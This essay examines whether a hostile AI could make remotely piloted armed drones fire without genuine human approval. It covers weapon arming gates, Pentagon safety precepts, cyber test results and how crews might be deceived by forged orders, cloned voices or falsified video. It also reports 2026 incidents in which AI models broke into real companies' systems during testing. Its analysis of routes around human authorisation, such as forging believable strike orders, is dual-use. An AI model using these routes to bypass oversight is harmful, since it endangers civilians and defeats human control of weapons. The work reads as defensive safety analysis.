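In a remote strike, equipment in the control station turns the pilot's trigger pull into a message, a satellite or radio link carries it to the aircraft, and a computer on board acts on it. That computer can check the message's format and credentials and whether the aircraft is in a mode that permits firing, but it cannot detect whether a person pulled the trigger. The general's approval, the lawyer's advice and the words "cleared hot" all come earlier, in exchanges between people, and the aircraft can fire without any record of them.

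If the release command is just a message that software accepts, human approval is a procedure that isn't built into the weapon. Writing about autonomous systems for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli said that "nothing in the wiring guarantees" that anyone exercises the judgement that policy demands. A remotely flown drone has a crew, but the crew's commands also reach it as electronic messages.

### Software gates and physical gates

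Engineers can put several kinds of gate between a command and a launch. A software gate is a condition that a program checks before it lets the firing sequence continue. A physical gate stays shut until someone moves, removes or fits a piece of hardware by hand.

The simplest physical safeguard is to leave the weapon unloaded. Another is a safing pin, a metal pin that keeps a weapon safe until someone on the ground crew pulls it. A switch on the outside of the aircraft can do the same job. An adversary that works only through networks can't pull a pin, so it would have to get a person to do it.

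A hostile AI could also wait until people have armed and launched the aircraft. Ground crews load a Reaper's missiles and pull the safety pins before takeoff because they can't do it in flight. These manual steps protect people from drones in hangars and on runways, but they have already been completed by the time an aircraft is over a town. They still limit a hostile AI to the aircraft that people have loaded and launched, which is presumably why the essay against remote-controlled weapons recommended requiring people to arm weapons by hand.

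Some safeguards are less physical than they look. In a crewed jet, engineers can wire the master arm switch into the firing circuit, so that no current reaches the weapon while the switch is off, whatever the computers do. The Reaper's crew is not on board, so the position of their switch has to be sent to the aircraft as data, which something on board must then act on. Unless the aircraft has a further interlock that the Air Force has not disclosed, the safeguard on board is software, or hardware that software operates.

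The value of a software gate depends on how easily the AI could alter it. A check that runs a fixed program on a separate processor, with only a narrow connection to other systems, could be nearly as good as a physical pin. But it must also require something the AI cannot supply. If it checks only that a command is correctly formatted, an AI that can format commands will get through even if it cannot alter the check.

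| Gate | What opens it | Could a command over a network open it? | When it protects people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon left unloaded | Ground crew fit the weapon | No | Until loading |
| Safing pin or hand-set switch on the aircraft | Ground crew pull the pin or move the switch | No | Until shortly before takeoff |
| No power to the firing circuit | A relay or similar device connects the power | Yes, if software operates the relay | In flight, until arming |
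| Authentication of the sender | A message with the right credentials | Yes, from a station that holds them | In flight, until release |
| Separate arm and fire messages | Both messages, in the right order | Yes, if one intruder can produce both | In flight, until release |
| The commander's approval | The controller tells the crew | The aircraft need not check for it | Only while the crew alone can fire |

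### What the Pentagon advises designers to build

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (DoD, 2021) covers most of these gates. It sets out 36 safety principles, or "precepts", for unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels. Nine are for programme managers, 12 concern operation and 15 concern design. Much of the substance is in the appendices, where a table for each precept gives its scope, its rationale and points for designers to consider.

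The guide is mainly about accidents. DoD defines the "mishap" it wants to prevent as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, whereas an adversary that takes over a drone and fires it intends the deaths. A few of the guide's examples involve a takeover, but many of its safeguards make most sense against faults and accidental operator inputs.

#### Who may consent to firing

OSP-8, the eighth operational precept, comes closest to guaranteeing human approval. It recommends that weapons "only be fired or released with human consent", or with the consent of the "control entity" if an operator has established or verified the criteria for firing beforehand. Those criteria can be a location, a time, an event or a change in the system's state.

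A control entity is whoever or whatever directly controls the system, and DoD allows it to be software. There must be a human "command entity" above it who can authorise it and withdraw that authorisation. The commander chooses whether a person or a machine has control. According to the DoD guide, a human controller "may no longer be a valid assumption" as systems become more autonomous.

So a program may consent to a shot, within limits that a person has set or checked. In one of the guide's examples, the launch sequence itself is a checkpoint that counts as authorisation to fire, so the operator's last decision would be to launch the drone. DoD does say it prefers human control over weapons release, and it requires weapons to meet Directive 3000.09 or pass the senior review under it.

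If software is the control entity, a hostile AI that corrupts it can give the consent itself. The AI still has to satisfy the criteria, but those are also data, so they help only if the AI can't change them or feed the system false information that meets them. The human commander can revoke the software's authority if the commander learns in time that something is wrong.

The guide is stricter about AI than about software in general. In the table for DSP-4, a design precept on unintended release, it states that AI must not control the systems that release weapons, and in another table it recommends keeping AI out of the engage and fire functions. Together with OSP-8, these tables seem to allow a conventional program, but not an AI, to consent to a shot. That rule is sensible for a designer, but an AI that broke into the conventional program would violate it, and the aircraft would still receive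 its commands from an approved source.

#### What makes a command valid

According to DSP-2, the system should carry out "valid commands only from the control entity". It should refuse anything else, report the refusal and fall back on a predefined action, which may be to do nothing.

This is a weaker barrier to bypass than it sounds, because DoD's clarification table defines "valid" commands as those the system is allowed to perform, or capable of performing, in its current mode. A command to fire is valid if the weapon is armed and the mode permits firing, regardless of whether a general approved the strike or whether the target is a school.

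The table separately calls for checks on the sender, including validation of control entities and measures to ensure that the platform receives commands from one authorised entity at a time. Those measures should stop a stranger with a transmitter, but they would do much less against an AI inside the real control station, because its messages would come from the authorised source. Armed forces usually encrypt their links, which makes it hard for outsiders to read or imitate the traffic, but encryption would also protect the commands of an intruder that controlled the sending station.

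#### Subverted control

Two of the precepts for programme managers concern loss of human control. Under PSP-5, managers should ensure that the system "does not allow subversion of an authorized human command or control". In the table, the probable source of subversion is the machine itself. The example given is a vehicle learning to get around obstacles, which switches off human control and has a collision that the operator could have prevented.

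The table then lists a larger problem, that a system's goals may diverge from those of its users. DoD calls it "completely unknown" whether designers can achieve full autonomy while preventing this, so the programme must make sure that people keep control if the goals do diverge. The guide gives no method for doing so, and AI researchers have been working on the same problem for years.

PSP-8 addresses outside interference and calls for authorised and secure control between the platform and its controller. In one of its examples, someone takes over an unmanned vessel and orders it to ram its host ship. In another, someone compromises a vessel's video and uses it to give the ship's crew false information about threats. The Pentagon's engineers had evidently considered both bypass and altered displays by 2021. Their main remedy is a robust link that reports its own status, along with a safe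 state for the system to enter if the link is lost or corrupted. This might not stop a hostile AI in the control station, because the AI could leave the link intact.

#### Unintended release

DSP-4 gives the most concrete advice. Designers should keep the platform's power away from the weapon's firing circuit until the controller intends to fire. Each weapon or platform should have its own identifier and respond only to arming and firing commands that include it. Firing should require at least two independent, validated messages in the right order, each resulting from a separate action by the control entity. The arm and fire messages should not both originate on the launching platform.

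That last condition would be a real obstacle to a hostile AI that had taken over only the aircraft's own computer, since at least one message would have to come from outside. This assumes the AI could not alter the check, which again depends on where the check runs. The condition would be less of an obstacle to an AI in the control station, where software turns the crew's actions into messages. An AI that controlled that software might be able to send the messages without any action by the crew. If the control entity is itself a program, "a separate action" means little more than a second output from that program.

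The examples in the table show that the engineers had faults and accidents in mind: an electrical short, a false radar image, and someone bumping the firing control for a vehicle's smoke grenades. Requiring two messages works very well against these because a random fault is very unlikely to produce both in the right order. That reasoning doesn't apply to an adversary that has studied the system, because it would choose its messages deliberately.

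A related operational precept, OSP-4, recommends loading or energising weapons as late as possible. DoD justifies this by the danger to personnel near the weapon and notes that crewed aircraft follow the same practice. The delay also shortens the time during which a bypass could succeed. Weapons still have to be loaded before takeoff, but they could be energised seconds before the shot if the hardware allows it.

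#### Common-cause failure

DSP-10 calls for designs that minimise common-cause failures and include at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent launch, release, firing or arming by itself. DoD wants these features to work against "commanded or uncommanded" launches. The word "commanded" matters here because an AI that bypassed the crew would be commanding a launch without authority.

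How much this precept helps depends on what "independent" means in practice. Two software checks on one computer may be independent in the sense that a bug in one doesn't affect the other, but a single intrusion could still disable both. Another precept recommends separating safety software physically as well as functionally, and gives the example of a ground vehicle whose stability checks run on a different processor from its navigation AI. The guide also suggests the abort function may need a separate command pathway. However, DSP-10 doesn't require either of the two safety features to be physical.

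The same table states a strong preference for safety built into the design over safety by procedure. This follows MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, which ranks ways of dealing with a hazard by effectiveness. Eliminating the hazard ranks first, followed by altering the design, adding engineered devices and adding warnings. Procedures, training, signs and protective equipment rank last. By that standard, an approval that consists entirely of rules and radio calls is among the weakest safeguards, even when no one is attacking.

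#### What the guide leaves to the designer

The precepts are guidance, meant to "influence, but not dictate" a design. A programme may depart from them if it records its engineering reasons and the official responsible for accepting the risk approves.

An earlier draft was firmer. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Demmick and Fornoff, 2018), a briefing on the draft by a Navy and an Army official, worded the design precepts with "shall", where the final text has "should". The draft also said that an operator "must" be able to abort the mission, which the final text weakened to "should", "if appropriate and feasible". OSP-8 in the draft required the operator to establish the firing criteria, while the final version lets the operator verify them instead. Demmick and Fornoff listed control by authorised entities among six areas that then had no meaningful safety guidance or policy. When DoD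 (2022) announced the finished guide, it described the precepts as an aid to programme managers.

Designers therefore decide most of what matters for a bypass, including how the aircraft authenticates a sender, whether a person or a program operates the relay that powers the weapon, and whether the two safety features share a computer. Budget and schedule presumably influence these choices. According to the guide, many current unmanned systems began as prototypes and reached the troops early, without an effective safety programme. The Reaper entered service in 2007, long before this version of the guide, and the guide doesn't show which of the precepts the Reaper satisfies.

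### What testers have been able to do

Tests are better evidence than guidance. The best-known public account of such tests is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. It covers tests from 2012 to 2017 of weapons that were still in development, so it is now dated, and it omits the weapons' names for secrecy.

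Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in those years had cyber vulnerabilities that could have compromised its mission. Test teams took full or partial control of systems, often quickly and with fairly simple tools. One two-person team took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Several teams could copy, change or delete data.

One team took over the operators' terminals. It could see what the operators saw in real time, manipulate the system and watch how they responded. Another team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. The message was a joke, but it shows that an intruder could put its own text on a military display.

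Operators often didn't notice the intrusions. One team worked for several weeks without detection, and another went undetected even though it was deliberately "noisy". In one test the intrusion alarm correctly detected the team's activity, but operators ignored it because it was always red. When a team forced a different system to restart, the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. Even operators who knew about an intrusion could not always stop it. In one case the team easily got around their attempts to block it, and in another the operators needed outside help to restore the system.

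GAO describes no test in which a team fired a weapon, and "full control" of a system need not include its firing circuit. The programmes still had time to fix the vulnerabilities the testers found, but they didn't always do so, and one had fixed only 1 of the 20 from an earlier assessment. Another system kept out remote users and failed only against insiders and people with physical access, which would be encouraging if the AI had only network access.

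Some programme officials objected that the testers had received more information than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real adversaries have far more time and money. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. The results probably understate what a capable and patient adversary could have done to those weapons at the time.

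Defenders have had time to improve since then. By 2018 the Pentagon had issued at least 15 policies and guidance documents on weapons security, and Congress had ordered it to evaluate the vulnerabilities of each weapon system by the end of 2019. The most recent overall figures are in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester. The report gives results for 12 systems on survivability, roughly the ability to keep working under physical or cyber attack. Six were survivable, four were not and two were partly so, and the failures were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities.

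That is better than the previous nine years, when 40 of 132 systems (30%) passed. But 12 systems are too few to establish a trend, and they were not a random sample. A weapon can also fail this test because an attacker can switch it off, which is a much smaller achievement than making it fire. The figures are better evidence of how common serious weaknesses still are than of how many weapons an intruder could turn against people.

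There may soon be less evidence of this kind. GAO reported in June 2026 that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the depth and breadth of the test director's oversight (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). The remaining staff oversee more programmes, often outside their own fields (Defense News, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", including in survivability, but it did not confirm any case of this.

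### Whether an AI could do what the testers did

The testers whose reports GAO reviewed were human. Until recently, people could reasonably doubt that an AI system could do comparable work without a skilled human directing it.

That became harder to believe in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed the largely AI-run intrusion that Oktenli cites. The attackers had used Anthropic's own model, and the company said they had succeeded in only a small number of cases.

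In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real systems that nobody wanted them to enter. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models did this during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

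Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's incident in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that Google's model had entered the systems of three companies.

These incidents show that AI models can now get into the networks of real organisations, and that an operator may be wrong to believe a model is safely contained. They are poor evidence that AI systems want to attack anyone, because the models were carrying out tasks that people had set them. The Pentagon's test teams often needed only basic tools against weapons in development, so a lack of skill no longer seems a strong reason to expect an AI to fail where they succeeded. However, the control station of an armed drone is a very different target from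 a company's internet-connected systems.

### Isolated and classified networks

One objection is that military networks are much harder to enter than company networks. Armed forces keep many of them off the public internet, restrict who may use them and employ people to defend them. An AI that can break into a company over the internet may still have no path to a Reaper's control station.

Some public evidence supports this. In its report for fiscal 2018, the test director's office found that its red teams, groups that attack a network with its owner's permission, were finding it harder to get through military defences or keep their access. But as ExecutiveGov reported in 2019, the office also warned that adversaries kept finding new vulnerabilities and ways to counter the defenders' fixes. It did not think the defence was improving faster than the attackers.

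Weapons are also less isolated than they may seem. GAO notes that removable media can give access even to "air gapped" systems, which have no direct internet connection, and that some weapons link to other systems that are online. Radio and radar receivers are possible entry points too, though programme officials often told GAO that their weapons were secure because they had no internet connection. A remotely flown drone cannot be isolated because it has to accept commands by radio. In fiscal 2023, the test director's office, DOT&E, found that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio caused critical mission disruptions.

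In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, said that "the adversary is in our networks." In 2022 DOT&E wrote that years of its assessments bore out the assumption that adversaries had already breached the department's networks. Neither statement indicates how close those adversaries came to any weapon system.

The public evidence is thinnest for the networks that matter most. One team in GAO's review could not use classified networks to attack a weapon because of security concerns, and another could not test a contractor's corporate network on which the weapon relied. DOT&E still lists networks and subsystems closed to cyber testing among the limitations of its 2025 work. These restrictions are understandable, but they mean the tests do not prove that the classified networks would withstand an attack. Classified results may settle the question for particular weapons,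 in either direction.

The argument from isolation also assumes that the AI starts outside. If the hostile AI were part of the targeting software, the risk would depend on whether any path leads from that software to the equipment that sends the release command. The safest arrangement would have no such path, so a person would have to carry each decision from one system to the other. But the Pentagon wants the Maven Smart System to connect data across its forces, and each new connection between sensors, targeting software and weapons makes that separation harder to keep.

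## Whether a crew can recognise a forged order

A hostile AI that can't access the equipment that sends the release command needs the crew to fire, and the most direct way to achieve that is to send them a forged order. The crew can check where an order came from and consider whether it makes sense. Armed forces have extensive procedures for checking the source, but they rely mostly on training, law and the people on shift to judge whether the order makes sense.

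### What the usual checks prove

American and allied radio manuals describe authentication in general terms but omit the codes, which are secret. For a drone crew, authentication depends on a few habits and some equipment.

A secure channel encrypts the traffic, so only stations that hold the current key can take part. If a message decrypts properly, it came from one of those stations, and modern systems usually also detect whether anyone altered it on the way. Because the key belongs to a station, it doesn't identify the person at the microphone.

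In challenge and reply, one station sends a short challenge and the other must give the matching answer from secret material that both hold. A correct answer shows that the other party has the material now, which a recording of an earlier conversation would not show. The U.S. Air Force manual for Reaper crews also calls for "challenge and response", but there it means that one crew member reads out a checklist item and another confirms it, which does not verify who sent the crew's orders.

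Read-back checks the content of an order. Under American close air support doctrine, the crew repeats at least the target's elevation, its location and any restrictions on the attack, and the controller confirms them. When attacking a set of coordinates, the crew reads them from the aircraft's own system, so the controller hears the numbers the weapon will use. This catches a swapped digit, which could otherwise send a missile to the wrong street.

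After several hours on one frequency, a crew knows the controller's voice, call sign and turns of phrase, and may notice a change. People routinely rely on this familiarity, although it is not a security system.

| Check | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure channel | The message came from a station with the key, and usually that it arrived intact | Who is using the station |
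| Challenge and reply | The other party holds the current secret material | Whether that party has release authority |
| Read-back | Both ends have the same target details | Whether those details describe a lawful target |
| Known voice or unit | The speaker sounds like someone the crew has worked with | Whether it is that person |

None of these checks shows that the order is right. If a general misreads a map and orders a strike on the wrong house, the order will pass all four.

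### Operation Corona

In 1943 the British tried to command German night fighters by voice, and their experience is still some of the best evidence on how crews respond to forged orders. The German pilots depended on ground controllers, who told them by radio where the British bombers were. In Operation Corona, which began that October, German speakers at a Royal Air Force (RAF) listening station at Kingsdown, in Kent, posed as those controllers. According to Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret*, high-powered transmitters in England made their voices loud enough to pass for the real controllers.

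West, one of Kingsdown's German-speaking operators, recalls in *RAF Bomber Command, "Y" Service (B.26 Group)* that the false controllers warned of fog so that pilots would land, and contradicted the real controllers' orders. They also read poetry and relayed Hitler's speeches, just to interfere.

Corona began on the night of 22–23 October 1943, during a raid on Kassel. The War Illustrated's *Now It Can Be Told!* (1946), drawing on an Air Ministry account, reported "chaos" in the German defences before the raid ended. The British speaker could mimic the German controllers, one of whom furiously warned the pilots to beware of another voice. When the German swore, the British speaker announced that the Englishman was now swearing. The German shouted back that he was the one swearing, not the Englishman. The controller couldn't prove his identity in any way the impostor couldn't copy, because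 both were using the same open frequency and the same language.

Corona achieved less that night than the story suggests. Fred Vogels' *KASSEL* reports that the German controller still identified the target correctly and that the RAF lost 43 of its 569 bombers. Corona did much better on 17–18 November, when 83 bombers attacked Ludwigshafen and the RAF lost one aircraft. A campaign report in Back to Normandy's *The 405 Sqdn left from Gransden Lodge at 1943-11-18 at 17:30* credits the false instructions with making most of the German fighters land early.

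| Night | Target | Bombers sent | Lost | Loss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22–23 October 1943 | Kassel | 569 | 43 | 7.6% |
| 17–18 November 1943 | Ludwigshafen | 83 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 18–19 November 1943 | Berlin | 444 | 9 | 2.0% |
| 18–19 November 1943 | Mannheim and Ludwigshafen | 395 | 23 | 5.8% |
| 20–21 January 1944 | Berlin | 769 | 35 | 4.6% |

According to Rugby Radio Station, the RAF used Corona on every raid from 3 November, so the later rows should all include it. On the January raid the false voices failed to confuse the defenders, who tracked the bombers in from the North Sea by radar. Raids differed in weather, route and size, and five rows are too few to separate the effect of Corona from everything else. They suggest, though, that a forged order that worked one night could fail the next.

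The Germans looked for ways to tell real orders from false ones. They had shot down a Lancaster bomber carrying a German speaker and radio jamming equipment, and they assumed the false orders came from aircraft like it. According to West, they reasoned that the RAF would not send women over Germany, so they switched to women controllers. They were right about the RAF's policy, but the false orders were coming from Kent, and the British put women on the air as well. Nelson Evening Mail's *BLUFF THAT WORKED* (1945) quotes the RAF's director of telecommunications, Air Commodore Dalton Morris, describing an English woman who had spent most of her life in Hamburg and had been standing by for the switch. West remembers one duel between two women that ended with both laughing and shutting down.

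The Germans also took other measures, as much to counter the RAF's radio jamming as its impostors. Controllers turned to Morse code, cut their transmissions to a few seconds, and interrupted music programmes to give quick orders. A forces' radio station played waltzes to send fighters to Munich and jazz to send them to Berlin. The British then jammed both the Morse and the music.

Sir Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, wrote in a dispatch quoted in *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare* that losses fell sharply after each new countermeasure and rose again as the Germans developed antidotes. He was writing about jamming of every kind, so the figures don't show how many aircraft Corona alone saved. Most of the accounts are also British, and several come from people who took part.

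Two things limit how far Corona applies to a drone crew. First, the German controllers spoke on frequencies that anyone with a transmitter could use. A modern encrypted link would have shut out Kingsdown, though not an AI already inside the network. Second, Corona's most successful orders were ones that a pilot flying at night had good reason to obey, such as an order to land because fog was closing in. None of these accounts describes a British operator persuading a German pilot to attack a German town.

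### Cloned voices

Kingsdown needed people who spoke perfect German and could do impressions. Software can now imitate a particular person from recordings, and impostors already use it against officials.

In June 2025 someone posing as Marco Rubio, the American Secretary of State, contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. According to a State Department cable that the Washington Post obtained, the impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style, and left voice messages for at least two of them on the messaging app Signal. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

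The FBI warned in May 2025 that impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials since April. In December it updated the warning and dated the activity back to 2023. Its main advice was to check the sender's identity through a number or contact that the recipient had found independently, which in effect means not accepting a voice as proof.

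Experiments suggest that people often can't tell a cloned voice from a real one. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people pairs of recordings and asked whether the speaker was the same. Listeners took a real voice and its AI clone for the same speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a single voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified the AI voices about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues (2025) found that listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, compared with 62% of real recordings.

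The listeners in these experiments heard strangers' voices. A crew that has talked to one controller all night would probably do better at spotting a fake, although radio removes much of what makes a voice distinctive. Voice-cloning software has also improved since 2025. It seems safest to assume that a familiar voice is now very weak evidence that an order is real.

The impostors in the Rubio case used a consumer app, where the recipients had no secret material to check the messages against. Crews on a military radio net do, so the case is weak evidence about whether an AI could forge a clearance to a Reaper crew. But officials don't always use the proper channels. In March 2025 senior members of the American government discussed imminent air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group without noticing that they had added a journalist by mistake. No crew took its orders from that chat, but a general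 deceived by someone impersonating a trusted superior on an app may then issue an order that passes every technical check.

In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a forged order to Ukrainian soldiers on a Ukrainian news site. It was a fake video in which President Zelensky appeared to tell them to lay down their arms. The video was crude, the government had warned people to expect something like it, and Zelensky answered it himself the same day. There is no sign that any unit obeyed. Better software would have made the video look more realistic, but few Ukrainian soldiers would have expected or wanted that order.

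### Which orders a crew must refuse

If the source checks out, the crew can still judge the order itself by comparing it with the rules of engagement, which it learned before the flight. Thompson adds that Reaper crews train to understand the commander's guidance and intent for a particular strike, so they should know roughly what kind of target the commander wants. An order far outside the rules ought to make the crew question it.

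Rules of engagement work well for excluding whole kinds of target. They may forbid strikes on mosques, outside a certain area, or without a particular officer's approval. But a crew can't use them to determine whether the men in a given courtyard are fighters. That requires evidence about the courtyard, and in a remote strike much of it arrives with the order.

The law also requires service members to refuse some orders, but fewer than people often suppose. Under American military law, wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful order is a crime, punishable by death in wartime. The *Manual for Courts-Martial*, which sets out how military courts apply that law, lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. A service member who disobeys such an order does so "at the peril of the subordinate". The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to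 commit a crime.

The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* also requires service members to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on the shipwrecked. But it doesn't require them to screen their superiors' orders for doubtful points of law, and they may presume that an order is lawful unless they know something specific to the contrary. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, likewise denies the defence of superior orders to someone who carried out a manifestly unlawful order.

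The law tells a crew to obey in doubtful cases, for good reasons. An army could not function if every private weighed every order, and a drone pilot in Nevada usually knows less about the battle than the commander who is in it. A forged order creates no duty to obey, since nobody with authority gave it, but the crew would learn only afterwards that it was forged.

People sometimes obey even manifestly unlawful orders. In October 1956 an Israeli Border Police commander told his officers to shoot Arab villagers who broke a new curfew, including those returning from work who had not heard of it. Officers posted to neighbouring villages mostly held their fire, but at Kafr Qasim the police killed nearly fifty people. An Israeli court later wrote that the illegality of such an order should fly above it like a black flag. Several officers evidently recognised that the order was illegal, but at least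 one carried it out.

### Three forged orders to one crew

Suppose a hostile AI sends a Reaper crew three orders on three different days. Each seems to come from the usual controller and passes every check on its source.

The first is an order to destroy a government building in the crew's own capital. An aircraft over the Middle East couldn't carry it out, so suppose this one is flying within the United States and, unusually, has live missiles on board. Almost any crew would refuse the order, or at least call to check it. There are no troops in contact, no ground force commander for the strike to support, and no rule of engagement that would permit it. The U.S. Air Force manual also prohibits crews from flying unbriefed missions, although it lets them modify a mission in the air when operations require it.

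Two Russian cases come close to testing this. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, but its officers refused. In October 1993 President Yeltsin ordered the army to attack the same building, where his opponents in parliament were holding out. The defence minister asked for the order in writing, and after he received it, tanks shelled the upper floors. So troops will fire on their own parliament if a political crisis has made the order believable. But Yeltsin was a real president in a public confrontation that had lasted two weeks, which an AI would struggle to fake.

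In the crowded market example, the crew can see the shoppers. If the order is simply to kill them, it is manifestly unlawful and a trained crew should refuse. A more careful forgery would include a reason, such as that a senior enemy commander is meeting someone at one of the stalls. The legality of the strike would then depend on proportionality. The crew can roughly judge the harm to civilians for itself, but it knows about the military advantage only from the message. Many crews would still balk at killing so many civilians, or ask the controller to wait until the commander had left. Some might accept that people with more information had already weighed the harm against the advantage.

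A forged order to strike a compound that the message describes as an enemy command post looks routine to the crew. The video shows walls, a few vehicles and some men going in and out, which would fit either a command post or a family business. Nothing in the rules of engagement forbids the strike, and the law tells the crew to presume that the order is lawful. The crew would need a specific reason to refuse, and the forger has not given them one.

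In October 2015 the crew of an American AC-130 gunship attacked the wrong building in Kunduz, Afghanistan, even though they were circling directly overhead and all their radio communications were genuine. They were looking for a government building that the Taliban had reportedly seized, but the coordinates led them to an open field. They searched nearby, found a large building that seemed to match the description, asked for clarification and received clearance. The building was a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and the attack killed at least 42 people.

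So the crew's judgement mainly protects against forged orders that seem implausible. The crew would likely recognise a forged order to attack the capital, might recognise one to attack the market, and would probably miss one to attack the compound. Better training would probably help with the market order, but it can't do much about the compound order, because a lawful order to strike a command post would look the same.

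How much this protects people depends on what the AI is trying to do. If it aims to destroy its own side's government, or to kill large numbers of people in cities far from any war, crews will find the targets absurd, and forged orders are a poor way to get them attacked. The AI would have to bypass the crew or convince them that they were looking at somewhere else. This substantially supports the Pentagon's position, since the scenarios that worry people most tend to require implausible targets.

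An AI with a smaller or subtler aim would have less trouble deceiving a crew. It might aim to kill a particular person in a war zone or to make a ceasefire collapse, and one believable order to strike a compound could achieve either. It is limited to places where armed aircraft are already flying and strikes are routine, but several million people live in such places.

### The people around the crew

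A crew doesn't receive orders in isolation. In Thompson's account, the crew usually reports the target first, so sudden clearance to strike a compound nobody had mentioned would be odd even if the compound looked right. The real controller, commanders and lawyer are also on duty, and none of them has heard of the strike. They keep logs and may be watching the same video, and any of them might ask why the aircraft has just armed a missile. The Reaper manual requires the pilot to announce every activation of the master arm switch, so at least the sensor operator would know about it.

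On this view, a forger has to keep a whole story consistent, possibly for several hours, among people who talk to one another. Corona partly supports this. The genuine controllers heard the impostors on the first night and warned their pilots, so the pilots knew that some of their orders were false but had no way to tell which.

Two experiments with nurses give a rough idea of how much colleagues help. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses, each alone on a ward, and tell them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade taking such orders by telephone, but 21 of the nurses set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them. Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew well and let them consult other people. Only 2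 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. The second study changed both things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered more. A drone crew facing an absurd order would have both advantages, since it knows its weapon and has people to ask. With an order to strike the compound, asking a colleague helps only if the colleague knows something about the place.

Staff further up the chain of command can also stop an extraordinary order by hesitating. On 11 September 2001, air defence officers received authority to shoot down hijacked airliners. The 9/11 Commission found that they did not pass it on to the fighter pilots over New York and Washington, partly because they weren't sure how the pilots would or should act on it. That order was genuine, but the officers would presumably have held back a similar forged order too.

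A forgery can also deceive someone who suspects it. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud but was reassured by a video call with the financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fake, and sent the fraudsters about 25 million dollars. The employee was right to check with other people, but the fraudsters controlled the call. A crew's questions are useful only if the answers come from a source the forger doesn't control, which is why the FBI advises people to look up a contact's phone number themselves.

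People can also have the right information and not use it. A minute before the gunship opened fire in Kunduz, the crew sent its headquarters the coordinates of the building it was about to attack. The headquarters had a list of places that American forces must not strike, which included the hospital, but nobody matched the coordinates to the list in time. Logs have a similar weakness. They are good evidence afterwards that no general approved a strike, and they might help prevent a second one, but they can help stop the first only if somebody reads them before the missile is launched.

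Armed forces could respond by making crews more suspicious, and up to a point they should. Calling a known number to confirm an order takes a few minutes, and many strikes can wait that long. When troops are under fire, the delay may lead to deaths, so commanders will be reluctant to require the call every time.

Suspicion can also lead people to dismiss something real, and the RAF learned to exploit this. On the night of 17–18 August 1944, according to *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare*, it staged a false raid towards Kiel, and German fighters went up in strength to meet bombers that never came. The next night the real force flew much the same route to Bremen, and the defenders took it for another trick and ignored it. A drone crew that had been fooled once by a false controller might be just as slow to believe the real one. The controller's call to abort a strike reaches the crew in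 the same way as the clearance to fire, and after a Hellfire's release the sensor operator has only seconds to decide whether the call is genuine.

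## Whether reviewers notice that what they are shown is false

A crew can question a routine-looking order only if something it sees doesn't fit. In a remote strike, the crew sees the target on a screen, and GAO's testers showed in the 2010s that an intruder can take over operators' terminals. It is harder to establish whether operators would notice a false picture, because there seems to be no published case of an adversary altering drone video to cause a strike. The closest evidence comes from the sabotage of an Iranian nuclear plant and from attacks that people approved on information that was wrong but not planted.

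### Sources that could contradict a false picture

Troops who can see a building directly are the best check on a picture of it, but their report usually has to reach the crew by radio, and an adversary with access to that radio net might block or imitate it. A second aircraft helps if it has its own camera, link and control station, because the adversary would then have to falsify two pictures and keep them consistent. Another agency may hold satellite images or intercepted calls on a separate system. The public internet can also help, for example if the building is a school with a website.

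Other sources look like confirmation but only repeat what the reviewer already has. If the controller, the commander and the lawyer all watch the crew's video, they add opinions but no new evidence. A map drawn from the same database as the target file will have the same wrong label. An officer who revalidates a target by rereading its old file learns only what the file's author believed. Two intelligence reports may go back to one informant, which analysts call circular reporting. The Reaper takes off with two cameras, but presumably both send their pictures down the same link, so the second camera protects less against an intruder than against a broken lens.

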